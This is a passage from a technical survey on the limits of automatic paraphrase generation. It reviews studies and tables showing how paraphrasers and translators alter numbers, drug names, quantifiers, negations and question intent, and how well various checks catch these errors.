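Another approach is to penalise copying directly. *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (Thompson and Post, 2020) uses a translation model for 39 languages to "translate" English into English. Ordinary beam search mostly produces copies or near-copies, so Thompson and Post lower the log-probability of any word that would complete a sequence of n words from the source, by λn⁴ for each n from 1 to 4. At their middle setting, λ = 0.003, an isolated copied word loses only 0.3% of its probability. A word that completes a four-word run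 also completes the shorter runs inside it, so it loses 0.003 × (1 + 16 + 81 + 256) = 1.06 in log-probability, which cuts its probability to about 35% of the original value. The penalty makes no exception for names. If the source contains "not respond to amoxicillin" and the output already contains "not respond to", the penalty falls on "amoxicillin", the word that most needs to be kept.

Thompson and Post had three crowd workers rate each paraphrase of 200 sentences for similarity to its source, on a scale from 1 to 100. Similarity fell as the penalty rose. At the strongest of their three settings, a sentence saying that developments in turnover and prices "are recorded" became one saying that they "were recorded". When Thompson and Post set the penalty so that their system had the same overlap with its sources as a generator trained on a later version of ParaBank, their system scored 87.5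 for similarity and the ParaBank one 81.0. They suggest that faults in the translated training pairs hurt the ParaBank generator. Raising the penalty therefore gives a system more variety and less similarity, but a better model can preserve more similarity at the same level of variety.

Reranking improves the output without changing the generator. It scores several candidates for similarity to the source and difference in wording, then selects the best. The results are only as good as the scores. If the scorer is iBLEU, generating more candidates makes it more likely that a fluent sentence that names the wrong drug will get a high score.

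### Targets for distance and similarity

Bandel and colleagues built the desired balance into the generator's input. Their model, QCPG, takes a sentence and three targets:

- Semantic similarity, as estimated by BLEURT, a learned measure that agreed best with human judgments among the ones they tried.
- Lexical distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one sentence's words into the other's, regardless of word order.
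- Syntactic distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence's upper-level grammatical tree into the other's, without the words.

Each of the three scores is on a scale from 0 to 100. During training, the model sees every source sentence with the three scores of its partner sentence and learns to produce the partner. A user can then ask for the scores of a good pair, so the model can learn from a corpus of mixed quality without imitating the average pair.

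A paraphrase generator cannot reach every target score for every sentence. Bandel and colleagues trained a second model to predict the typical scores for paraphrases of a given sentence, and the user sets targets as offsets from that prediction. Moderate offsets worked as intended on image captions, questions from WikiAnswers and sentences from ParaBank. When the requested lexical or syntactic distance was too far from typical, the generator responded less to the target and its output moved back towards its usual level.

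With well-chosen offsets, QCPG's paraphrases were on average both more varied and more similar to their sources than those of the same kind of model without targets. But across the range of offsets, settings that gave more similarity gave less variety. The comparison also measures similarity with BLEURT, and the model had learned to meet BLEURT targets, so some of the gain may reflect higher BLEURT scores without closer meaning.

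### What human paraphrases reveal about similarity scores

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, used the same three measures to compare human and machine paraphrases. Their dataset, ParaNLU, rewords 1,000 reasoning problems from four collections. Crowd workers wrote 7,782 of the paraphrased problems. The other 7,295 came from QCPG, run with a range of targets, and a version of GPT-3, run at a temperature of 0.7. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase and kept only those that preserved the problem's correct answer and fitted the situation it described. Four judges agreed well on a sample of 100 (κ = 0.81).

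Human paraphrases varied the wording more than machine paraphrases did. Across the four collections, average lexical distance was 34 to 40 for human paraphrases and 24 to 31 for machine paraphrases, while average syntactic distance was 22 to 27 and 19 to 22, respectively. Human paraphrases had lower BLEURT similarity in every collection, by 8 to 10 points, averaging 59 to 67 compared with 67 to 76 for machine paraphrases.

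All these paraphrases had passed the same check, so the lower scores do not mean that the crowd workers made more errors that changed the answer. Some of the gap may still reflect real differences in meaning, because the rules allowed small additions. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" was an acceptable version of "The man got a discount", although it adds an amount and a method. The crowd workers saw the whole problem, which gave them material for such details, while the machines saw only the sentence to reword. A display of word overlap also encouraged the workers to use new wording.

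The other possible cause is that BLEURT lowers its score when sound paraphrases use unfamiliar words. The study can't separate the two causes, but one result hints that lost equivalence may not fully explain the lower scores: an entailment model found two-way entailment only 3% to 4% more often in the machine paraphrases. Either way, a filter with a high similarity threshold would discard human rewordings more often than machine ones and leave a narrower set. On three of the four collections, a classifier also gave more consistent answers across machine paraphrases than across human ones, so testing it with machine paraphrases alone would have made it look more robust.

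### Instructions that name one type of edit

Users can ask an LLM rewriter for a particular edit instead of a general paraphrase. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5. The study used ten edit types, ten sentences for each type and five ways of setting up the model, which gave 500 outputs. Fifteen students judged whether the requested edit was present and correct.

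ChatGPT succeeded in 82% of requests to change the word order and in 78% of requests to replace a word with one of the same meaning. It succeeded in only 46% of requests for derivational changes, such as turning "a smiling policeman" into "a policeman smiled", and in 38% of requests involving subordinate clauses. The lowest rate, 34%, was for changes between compact and spelled-out forms, such as "the patient's response" and "the response of the patient". Edits that affect several parts of a sentence at once were generally harder than local ones.

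These rates measure how often the model followed the instruction, and most failures did not harm the meaning. In 60% of the failures the model made a different type of edit, and in 21% it returned the sentence unchanged. Meier and colleagues report that 17% of the failures changed the meaning. About 40% of outputs were failures, so roughly 7% of all outputs both failed and changed the meaning. The total share that changed the meaning would be higher if some successful edits also did so. Only one student judged each output. Agreement on whether the meaning had survived was high (κ = 0.92), but it was measured on a handful of examples that the researchers had written for the purpose.

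The study's standard for preserved meaning was also loose. One type of edit was adding or deleting words. The study's opening example is an accepted paraphrase in which "the cargo" becomes "the explosives", which is an addition under the strict definition.

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer models as part of a framework for checking whether users' phrasing changes language models' answers. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for up to five versions of each text, using one of five instructions, such as to make the text more formal or to use African American English (AAE). The texts were short scenes from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases and accepted those that followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning.

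The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates by multiplying the share of paraphrases that the annotators rejected by the share of those rejections that were for changed meaning.

| Edit | Words changed (%): GPT-4o | Words changed (%): DeepSeek | Accepted (%): GPT-4o | Accepted (%): DeepSeek | Rejected for meaning (%): GPT-4o | Rejected for meaning (%): DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
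| Prepositions | 6.7 | 13.9 | 82.2 | 65.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Synonyms | 25.9 | 25.9 | 76.7 | 62.3 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| Active or passive voice | 14.1 | 25.8 | 33.4 | 38.5 | 20.8 | 10.6 |
| Formal style | 23.3 | 22.5 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| AAE | 5.4 | 21.9 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The amount of rewording does not predict meaning errors well. Formal style and synonym substitution changed similar shares of the words, but synonym substitution led to about five times as many rejections for changed meaning with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek. In one text about two friends who were "interested" in becoming a family's roommate, DeepSeek replaced "interested" with "fascinated". The exact rates are uncertain because each rejection was counted under only one reason, so a paraphrase rejected for ignoring the instruction may also have changed the meaning. Annotators also agreed poorly on the synonym paraphrases,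 with κ at 0.23 for GPT-4o's output and 0.16 for DeepSeek's.

Generating several versions and choosing among them helps, but less than the acceptance rates for single attempts suggest. DeepSeek's changes of voice were acceptable 38.5% of the time. If its five attempts at each text had been independent, 91% of texts would have had at least one acceptable version, but only 76% did, because some sentences are hard to rewrite in another voice. An automatic filter also has to find the acceptable version. Chataigner and colleagues combined a similarity threshold, a check for unnatural wording and a check that the paraphrase made the requested edit. Annotators had accepted 93% of the formal paraphrases that passed this filter, 67% of the synonym paraphrases and 43% of the changes of voice.

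The framework's baseline was a request for up to five paraphrases of no specified type. Chataigner and colleagues compared the baseline with type-specific paraphrasing by measuring how each affected nine other language models, which answered original and reworded versions of BBQ and general-knowledge questions. The average effects were similar, but testing each edit type separately showed differences that the baseline hid. On BBQ questions about disability, for example, the accuracy of the largest Gemma 3 model tested fell by 7.3% after changes of voice and by 3.5% after uncontrolled paraphrasing.

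Some of that larger drop may come from bad paraphrases, since the filter let through many faulty changes of voice. The human annotation covered only the controlled edits, so the comparison with the baseline does not show whether naming an edit preserves meaning better. It might, because the plain request produced mostly formal rewording and synonyms, according to the imprecise automatic rules, and it would be easy to ask only for the safer of those two.

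### Writing from a meaning graph

Another way to control a paraphrase is to hide the source's wording from the generator. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents a sentence as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links are the relations between them. For the running example, the graph would have a node for responding, marked as negative, with links to the patients, the drug and the time limit. A generator that sees only this graph has to choose its own wording, but the graph still shows it who did what.

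Jangra, Nema and Raghuveer (2022), in *T-STAR*, used such graphs for style transfer, which rewrites a text in another style. Their styles were those of the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare and telephone conversation. One model converts the source into a graph, and another uses the graph to write a sentence in the target style. They mainly compared T-STAR with STRAP, a 2020 system that paraphrases the source into plain English and then rewrites the paraphrase in the target style. They took 500 sentences for each of the 12 pairings of styles, and three people sorted each of the resulting 6,000 outputs into one of four categories. The iterative version of T-STAR in the table was trained for a second round on data that the first version helped create.

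| Judges' verdict | STRAP | T-STAR | Iterative T-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 10.5% | 19.4% | 24.8% |
| Addition | 39.4% | 24.5% | 22.6% |
| Different meaning | 35.4% | 33.7% | 37.0% |
| Omission | 14.8% | 22.5% | 15.6% |

The graph removed many additions, as expected when the writing model has a list of the content to express. It did little to reduce outputs with a different meaning, and three-quarters of the best system's outputs still had an error. Style transfer is a harder test than ordinary paraphrasing. STRAP turned Romeo's "Thus with a kiss I die" into a line about "dying to get a kiss", while T-STAR wrote "i die with a kiss".

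Errors in the graph also carry over into the paraphrase. Jangra and colleagues traced omissions to graphs that had left out entities or whole clauses. Even a correct AMR graph normally leaves out tense, so "did not respond" and "will not respond" have the same graph, and the text generator cannot determine from it which one the source used.

The automatic scores show that some of the improvement came from staying closer to the source. Overlap with the source, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.063 for STRAP, 0.093 for T-STAR and 0.116 for the iterative version. A simpler version of T-STAR, whose graph-building model was trained without stylised sentences, had the highest similarity to the source, but it also had the highest overlap, 0.159, and often failed to change the style. The iterative version is a better compromise. Its similarity score was 0.715, compared with 0.563 for STRAP, and only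 slightly fewer of its outputs were in the right style (77%, compared with 80%).

### Whether newer models have escaped the trade-off

The results for formal style are the best evidence of progress. GPT-4o changed nearly a quarter of the words, and annotators rejected only about 2% of its paraphrases for changed meaning. Training can also improve control over the type of edit. Meier and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on a paraphrase corpus, then trained it further on their annotators' preferences. Its success rate rose from 11% to 34% with the further training, compared with 14% for the original model. This rate again measures whether the model made the requested edit, not whether it kept the meaning.

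A model that had escaped the trade-off would keep the same error rate as it produced more variety. The preposition edits provide a rough test, because a sentence has only so many prepositions that can change. GPT-4o produced an average of 1.2 versions per text and DeepSeek 3.3, out of a possible five. With acceptance rates of 82% and 65%, this comes to about 1.0 acceptable and 0.2 unacceptable versions per text for GPT-4o, and 2.1 and 1.2 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's extra versions therefore included almost as many unacceptable ones as acceptable ones. This is weak evidence about meaning errors, because most of those unacceptable versions broke the instruction without clearly changing the meaning, and because the comparison is between two models rather than two settings of one.

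Both models now have successors, which may well make fewer errors for the same amount of rewording. Better models can find more of a sentence's natural, accurate rewordings, but only so many exist. A user who keeps asking for new versions of a sentence about 12 patients, 40 patients and amoxicillin will eventually get repeats, awkward sentences or changed facts. The risk of changed meaning is therefore greatest when many different rewordings are needed, as they are in a broad test of a classifier.

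## Changed numbers, names and quantifiers

Numbers and names have few accurate substitutes, so a generator usually has to copy them exactly. Quantifiers such as "at least", "most" and "all" have many fluent substitutes, but few preserve the meaning. The running example, "At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks", contains numbers, a name and a quantifier.

### Why exact copying fails

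Language models read and write text in pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one piece, while a rare name or a long number breaks into several. If "amoxicillin" is split into "am", "ox" and "icillin", a generator has to choose three pieces correctly in a row to write it. The probabilities at each step depend on both the source and what usually comes next in the training text. If the generator picks "amp" first, "icillin" will almost certainly follow, and the sentence will name a different drug, ampicillin, while being as fluent as the correct one. Long numbers cause a similar problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, note that the usual splitting method cuts long strings of digits into fragments of different sizes, so a translation model has to learn how the fragments depend on one another.

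*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes two ways a model can copy a text. It can keep track of its position in the source and copy the token at that position, or it can search the source for the last few tokens it wrote and copy whatever follows them. The paper conjectures that real models mix the two, since their accuracy falls as a text gets longer or more repetitive. The second method goes wrong when two passages begin with the same words. If a report says that one drug failed in "12 of the 40 patients" and another in "12 of the 45", the words "12 of the" are followed by 40 in one place and 45 in the other.

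A current model should be able to copy a two-digit number correctly. According to *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), frontier models that copy random strings accurately fail on repetitive ones. When asked to copy strings of 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, stopped early in another and returned nothing in a third. But small risks of error add up in long documents, and *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives this as one reason why exact transcription remains unreliable. The paper also suggests that instruction tuning may work against exact copying by rewarding concise, helpful answers, which encourages models to summarise or restructure.

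The wrong values also follow a pattern. Under Benford's law, the leading digit in many collections of real-world numbers is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found this distribution in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, then tested six open models on arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. Mistral-7B often produced the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, and the first wrong digit in its incorrect answers was skewed even further towards small values. In the test closest to copying, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had to double the last number in a list. Given a list ending in 1.81, 8.26, it identified 1.81 as the last number.

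Switching off a small set of internal units that favoured particular digits corrected some of the wrong answers, so the bias causes some of the errors. The study tested small models on arithmetic and gives no error rate for paraphrasing. Still, with the same mechanism, a paraphraser would be likely to replace a rare name with a common one, such as "amoxicillin" with "penicillin", or an awkward number with a round one, such as 12 with 10.

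### Which direction of entailment fails

Quantities lie on a scale, so a sentence with a changed quantity often still entails its source or follows from it. If the drug name is wrong, neither sentence entails the other. Each row of the table changes one part of the running example.

| Changed part | Source entails rewording | Rewording entails source |
|---|---|---|
| At least **10** of the 40 patients | Yes | No |
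| **Exactly** 12 of the 40 patients | No | Yes |
| **Up to** 12 of the 40 patients | No | No |
| **Most** of the 40 patients | No | Yes |
| **All** 40 patients | No | Yes |
| within **a month** | Yes | No |
| within **six months** | No | Yes |

"Did not respond within a month" is a weaker claim than "did not respond within six weeks", because a patient who did not respond within six weeks also did not respond within a month.

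Two common rewordings are missing from the table because their meaning depends on the reader. Some readers take "12 of the 40 patients did not respond" to mean exactly 12, and others take it to mean 12 or more, which makes it equivalent to the source. "Many of the 40 patients" has no fixed threshold. If "many" means at least 10, the source entails the rewording, and if it means at least 20, the rewording entails the source. The two are equivalent only for a reader whose threshold is 12.

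Suppose a classifier must decide whether a text says that most patients failed to respond. The correct answer for the source is "no". The paraphrases with "most" and "all" change the correct answer to "yes", and those in the other rows do not change it.

### The number-comparison test

The direct test for changed numbers extracts the numbers from both texts, puts them in a standard form and compares the two collections. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) uses a typical extraction rule. It matches runs of digits with optional commas, decimals and a percent sign, skips runs that start right after a letter, and deletes the commas. From "CO2 levels rose by 3.5% across 1,200 sites in 2020", it extracts 3.5%, 1200 and 2020.

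Some researchers use the comparison to filter paraphrases. For *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased mathematics questions, and a program accepted a paraphrase only if it contained the same numbers as the original, each appearing equally often. Otherwise the program reran the prompt until the numbers matched.

A rule that compares only digits checks 12 and 40 in the running example, so it would accept a rewording that changed "six weeks" to "eight weeks". Converting number words to digits fixes this by adding 6 to the comparison. But the improved rule still accepts "At least 6 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within 12 weeks", which swaps the 6 and the 12. It also accepts "up to 12" for "at least 12", "six months" for "six weeks" and "ampicillin" for "amoxicillin".

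The test also fails some paraphrases that preserve the meaning, such as "at least 30% of the 40 patients" and "within 42 days". The share of paraphrases that fail can therefore be higher or lower than the share with a wrong quantity.

Names can go through the same steps, but they are harder to extract and standardise. Nakajima and Mizuno count words of three or more characters that begin with a capital letter, except ordinary words at the start of a sentence. This rule finds nothing in the running example, where the drug's name is in lower case. A program could find it with a list of drug names, but would also need a record that Amoxil is the same drug.

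Detecting a correct number in the wrong place requires checking how the words relate to each other. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) presents a method that breaks a generated sentence into grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its object, and estimates whether the source supports each link. The method located wrongly paired subjects and objects that a whole-sentence entailment model tended to miss. But it gives a high score to a sentence that leaves out critical information, because the source supports every remaining link.

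### An audit of 400 paraphrases

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, paraphrased questions to test how consistently models answer them. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at a temperature of 0.8, and prompted it to preserve every number, the structure, any named entities and the correct answer. The 200 questions came in equal shares from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions), one-step arithmetic and factual questions with numerical answers. They generated two paraphrases of each question and audited all 400.

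Singh and colleagues removed thousands separators and trailing punctuation, then compared the numbers in each original and its paraphrase, counting repeats. The numbers differed in 13 paraphrases, or 3.25%. They describe the quantities in all 13 as equivalent. For example, "a decade" had become "10 years", and "triple digits" had become "above 99". Some of the changes made a question easier. In one problem, two of five pen pals dropped out, and the paraphrase replaced this with "the remaining 3", so the reader no longer had to subtract.

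The audit therefore found no wrong numbers, although it could not detect a correct number in the wrong place. The sample is also small. If the true error rate were 1.5% per question, an audit of 200 questions would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. The comparison also does not cover names or questions that contain no numbers.

Two other faults mattered more. Six paraphrases, all of GSM8K questions, stopped mid-sentence, a rate of 6% in that set. The likely cause is a 96-token output limit, since GSM8K questions were the longest. Singh and colleagues call all 13 paraphrases that failed the number comparison equivalent to the originals, so the comparison seems to have accepted these six. Math word problems like these usually end with the actual question, so a truncated paraphrase can lose the question and keep every number.

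The model also wrote the same paraphrase twice for 138 of the 200 questions, including 96% of the arithmetic ones. The 400 paraphrases therefore include at most 262 different ones, and most questions were tested with only one distinct rewording. For eight GSM8K questions, the rewordings were so uninformative that the model's answers to them had to agree.

Other checks on reworded questions and claims found similarly few problems, but they did not sort the errors by type, so it is unclear how many were changed numbers or names. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged whether the two formulations in each of 1,072 pairs asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with an automatic check on 97.7% of the pairs from GSM8K, 96.9% of those from SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions). In *How Robust Is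 Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers who checked 282 rewritten claims agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed on which claims had changed.

### Rates for rewritten scientific abstracts

Numbers and names survive much less often when a model rewrites a longer text more freely. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS, which yielded 91,953 usable rewrites. Each model condensed an abstract into bullet points, then expanded the points into a new abstract of at most 250 words. The second request did not include the original, so any number missing from the points was lost.

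Nakajima and Mizuno measured the share of the original's numerals and capitalised terms that reappeared in the paraphrase. Abstracts with no numerals (about 32% of the originals) or no capitalised terms (14%) got a perfect score on the corresponding measure, which raises the averages. The last column of the table gives the averages calculated without those abstracts.

| Items | Model version | Average share kept | Share kept where the original had any |
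|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | Llama 4 Maverick (lowest) | 74.8% | 63% |
| Numerals | Muse-Glimmer (highest) | 90.4% | 86% |
| Capitalised terms | GPT-5.6 Terra (lowest) | 70.4% | 66% |
| Capitalised terms | Qwen2.5 (highest) | 87.0% | 85% |

Newer models were not consistently better, although the newest, Muse-Glimmer, was the best at keeping numerals. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and GPT-5.6 Terra from June 2026.

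These figures are not error rates, because an item counts as lost whether the model left it out, changed it or only wrote it differently, as when 0.37 becomes 37%. Condensing a text can also cause omissions that a plain request to paraphrase would not. The measure doesn't count numbers that a model invents, since it covers only those in the original.

Two people also compared 80 rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick with the originals. Both noted missing details, a category that included numbers and method names. One rewrite narrowed a finding about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians", and another changed the notation of a unit but not the unit. Nakajima and Mizuno did not count how many rewrites contained each kind of content change, so there is no separate rate for altered names, dates or units.

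### Earlier rates from translation systems

Older figures exist for encoder-decoder translation models, the kind used in back-translation. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested two commercial systems and a set of research models on sentences containing random numbers, translating between English and German, Chinese, Tamil or Nepali. A translation passed only if its number was exactly right. For whole numbers written as digits, the commercial systems averaged pass rates of 88.5% and 96.0%, and the research models averaged 92.8%. Numbers written as words had the lowest average pass rate, at 70.8% overall.

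Some failures fit the copying problems described above. Given 1000009, one commercial system wrote 100009 and a research model wrote 10009, both dropping zeros from a run of identical digits. Others were conversion errors. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, so a translator has to recalculate "100.01 million", and one system produced 110.01 million. One system translated "decimetres" as "meters".

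In round-trip translation, either step can change a number. The research models passed 94% of the whole-number tests from English to Chinese and 90% in the other direction, so if the errors were independent, about 85% of numbers would be correct after both steps. But some errors cancel. German uses a comma where English uses a decimal point, and the systems often left the original mark in place. If a model wrongly keeps the point in 9.718 when translating into German and again when translating back, the final English number is correct.

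The tests deliberately used long and awkward numbers, and the systems date from 2021 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current back-translation of ordinary text. More recent work shows that the problem persists. Kopanov and Atanasova attributed the poor results for news in their 2026 round-trip translations partly to distorted names and dates, but did not count such errors separately.

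### The missing rates for quantifiers

There is the least evidence on quantifier errors. The number comparisons above treat "at least 12", "up to 12" and "exactly 12" as the same, so they cannot be used to estimate how often quantifier errors occur.

The closest measurement comes from mathematics. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven language models restate results in the terms of a neighbouring field. For example, a vector space is a special kind of module. Every vector space has a basis, but not every module does, so a model that replaces "vector space" with "module" makes the statement false even though it keeps the word "every". Each model restated 45 results in more general terms and 45 in more specific ones. Restating in general terms widened the claim to cover more objects in 60.6% of rewrites and never narrowed it. Restating in specific terms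 narrowed the claim in 28.3% of rewrites and widened it in 0.3%. A widened claim entails the source but is not entailed by it, and the reverse holds for a narrowed claim.

Ordinary paraphrasing does not require a model to change the level of generality, so the 60.6% figure is not an estimate for it. In a separate pool of 1,188 rewrites by two models, Wang, Wang and colleagues classified 466 as failures and labelled 2.8% of those as quantifier inversions, a term that usually refers to swapping "for every" and "there is". That is about 13 cases, or 1.1% of all the rewrites, which came from the same unusual task.

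Instructions can help with widening. When Wang, Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to state every condition needed for a result of equal strength, it stated the missing condition in 33 of 37 cases, compared with 8 without that instruction. But it also stated the condition more often where the new wording already implied it, in 25 of 37 cases compared with 19.

A rewording can also drop the quantifier altogether. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) calls the result a generic and gives the example "children like sweets", which could refer to some, most or all children. The running example would become "Patients do not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks." Twelve failures among 40 patients do not establish this general claim, and because the claim allows exceptions, it does not establish how many of the 40 failed to respond. A filter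 that looked only for altered numbers would miss this error, but one that also required every source number to reappear would reject the sentence.

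## Dropped negations and changed intent

Dropping "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving it grammatical and fluent. For example, "At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks" becomes "At least 12 of the 40 patients did respond to amoxicillin within six weeks," which would look normal in a hospital report. Similarity scores also tend to stay high, since nearly all the other words are the same.

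### How a negation moves

The scope of a negation is the words it applies to. In the running example, "not" applies to "respond to amoxicillin within six weeks" but not to "at least 12 of the 40 patients". A generator that replaces "did not respond" with "failed to respond" must give "failed to" the same scope. The table assumes that each patient either responded or did not.

| Rewording | Relation to the source |
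|---|---|
| At least 12 of the 40 patients **failed to** respond to amoxicillin within six weeks. | Equivalent |
| **No more than 28** of the 40 patients responded to amoxicillin within six weeks. | Equivalent |
| **Fewer than 12** of the 40 patients responded to amoxicillin within six weeks. | Stronger, since at least 29 did not respond |
| At least 12 of the 40 patients responded to amoxicillin, but **not within six weeks**. | Stronger, since they responded later |

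The third rewording would be correct if the source said "it is not true that at least 12 patients responded". A check that compares numbers would accept it and reject the second rewording, which preserves the meaning.

*Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* uses the term "negation switching" for a change in the position of a negation, and counts the meaning as lost if its scope differs significantly. Labelled examples of this edit are scarce. A corpus described in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* contains 20, compared with 4,733 additions and deletions.

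Double negation makes meaning errors harder to track. "None of the 40 patients failed to respond" means that all of them responded. If a generator drops either "none" or "failed to", the sentence means that nobody responded. If it drops both, the meaning stays the same.

Small changes to an exception can also change an instruction's meaning. "Do not stop the amoxicillin unless a rash appears" forbids stopping when there is no rash. Replacing "unless" with "if" forbids stopping when there is a rash, and leaving out the clause forbids it always. "Stop the amoxicillin if a rash appears" looks closer, but it requires stopping when a rash appears, while the original only permits it. The studies below give no separate error rates for exceptions.

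### Rates of loss in translation

Machine translation has the longest record of measured negation errors, and the rates apply to back-translation too. In *It's not a Non-Issue*, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) examined systems from the 2018 and 2019 rounds of an annual translation competition. They took sentences whose human English translation contained a negation and marked each system translation with a glaring meaning error related to the negation. The error rate was 17.2% from Turkish, 11.0% from Lithuanian, 8.3% from Russian, 7.5% from German and 2.7% from Finnish.

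Hossain and colleagues attribute much of this variation between languages to grammar. Turkish marks negation with a syllable inside the verb that changes form, while Finnish uses a separate negative verb that is easy to spot. In one Turkish sentence, advice not to run for public office "if you can't take heat from voters" became a statement that such people are candidates. Some errors did not involve a missing "not". A Lithuanian lawyer who wanted a not-guilty verdict reversed became, in English, one who wanted a conviction lifted. Outright contradictions were rare.

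Average scores on the competition's test sets understate the problem for text such as online reviews, where 23% to 29% of sentences contain a negation, compared with 9.6% to 20% in the test sets.

*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) sorted the errors by type for four translation directions.

| Direction | Negations checked | Dropped | Wrong scope | Verb wrong or meaning reversed | All errors |
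|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 278 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| German to English | 250 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| English to Chinese | 437 | 3.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Chinese to English | 563 | 4.1% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 8.3% |

If the errors in the two steps of round-trip translation were independent, about 9% of negations would come back wrong through German and 14% through Chinese. The second step can reverse a misplaced decimal point, but it is unlikely to restore a dropped "not" because the word is missing from its input.

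To find out why negations were dropped, the study also measured how information flows through the network. Information reached the decoder about as well for dropped negations as for translated ones. The study suggests that the training data may be the cause instead. Good translators often express a negation without a negative word, as when "not happy" becomes "sad". An automatic count found a negative word on only one side of 17.4% of the Chinese-English training pairs, though a manual check of 100 pairs found 30 misclassified. Such pairs can be correct translations, yet they may weaken the link between "not" and its counterpart. Results from a scoring test on English-to-Chinese translation are consistent with this explanation. The model scored the correct translation above one with an extra negation 99.0% of the time, but above one with a missing negation only 92.1% of the time.

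Current models do much better. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) report in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* that six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters kept negations almost perfectly when translating between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Many of the test sentences were easy, with a single clause and an explicit "not".

Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to make a model drop negations when translating. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between negated sentences and the same sentences without the negation, then subtracted this average while the model translated. For English sources, this removed the negation in 77% to 95% of translations, depending on the model, and left the rest of the content intact. The experiment shows that a model can drop only the negation, but because the error was induced, it doesn't measure how often this happens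 without intervention.

### Rates of loss in paraphrases

The closest measurement for a dedicated paraphrase generator is in Rezaei and Blanco's *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024). They tried to rewrite negated sentences without negation to help a question-answering model, and checked 100 samples from each of three methods by hand.

| Method | Still contained a negation | Kept the meaning |
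|---|---|---|
| First output of a T5 model trained on ChatGPT's paraphrases | 60% | 90% |
| First of that model's five outputs without a negation | 46% | 83% |
| A T5 model trained to write without negation | 23% | 64% |

The more strongly a method favored removing the "not", the more often it changed the meaning. Some outputs deleted the negated content. An "unpopular central government" became a "central government", and a sentence about the makeup of bone no longer mentioned the 70% that is inorganic. Another source sentence said that a date was "not used in modern times", and its paraphrase said that the date "was used in the ancient times", which the source does not claim.

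The 10% of plain paraphrases that changed the meaning include errors of every kind, so the share that dropped a negation could be much smaller. With only 100 samples, the true overall rate of meaning changes could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

There seems to be no comparable figure for the LLM rewriters of 2025 and 2026. Audits such as the one by Chataigner and colleagues counted changed meanings without separating lost negations from other errors. The translation results suggest that the rate is low when a rewriter can keep the "not". Rephrasing without it takes more understanding, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested recent models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. When a model had answered the plain version correctly, it changed its answer to the negated version in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.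 The test used question answering, but a rewriter that turns "did not respond" into an affirmative phrase also has to work out what can still be true given the negation.

### What a question or command must preserve

Rewording a question can change the request while keeping every detail. "Which patients did not respond to amoxicillin?" and "How many patients did not respond to amoxicillin?" share the same drug, patients and negation, but the answer to the first is a list and the answer to the second is a number. Such a change can move the text into a different category for a classifier that sorts requests, as has happened with rephrased chatbot questions.

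Xu, Semnani and colleagues (2020), in *AutoQA*, made this condition exact. Their toolkit trains parsers, programs that translate questions into database queries. Each source question has a query in a formal language, and a rewording is wrong if it calls for a different query. The toolkit applies the test in five steps:

1. Templates generate questions about a database, each paired with its query.
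2. BART, an encoder-decoder model that Xu and colleagues trained on back-translated pairs, writes several rewordings of each question.
3. A parser trained only on the template questions translates each rewording into a query.
4. The toolkit keeps the rewording if this query is identical to the original one, and otherwise discards it.
5. A new parser learns from the template questions and the surviving rewordings, and the cycle can start again.

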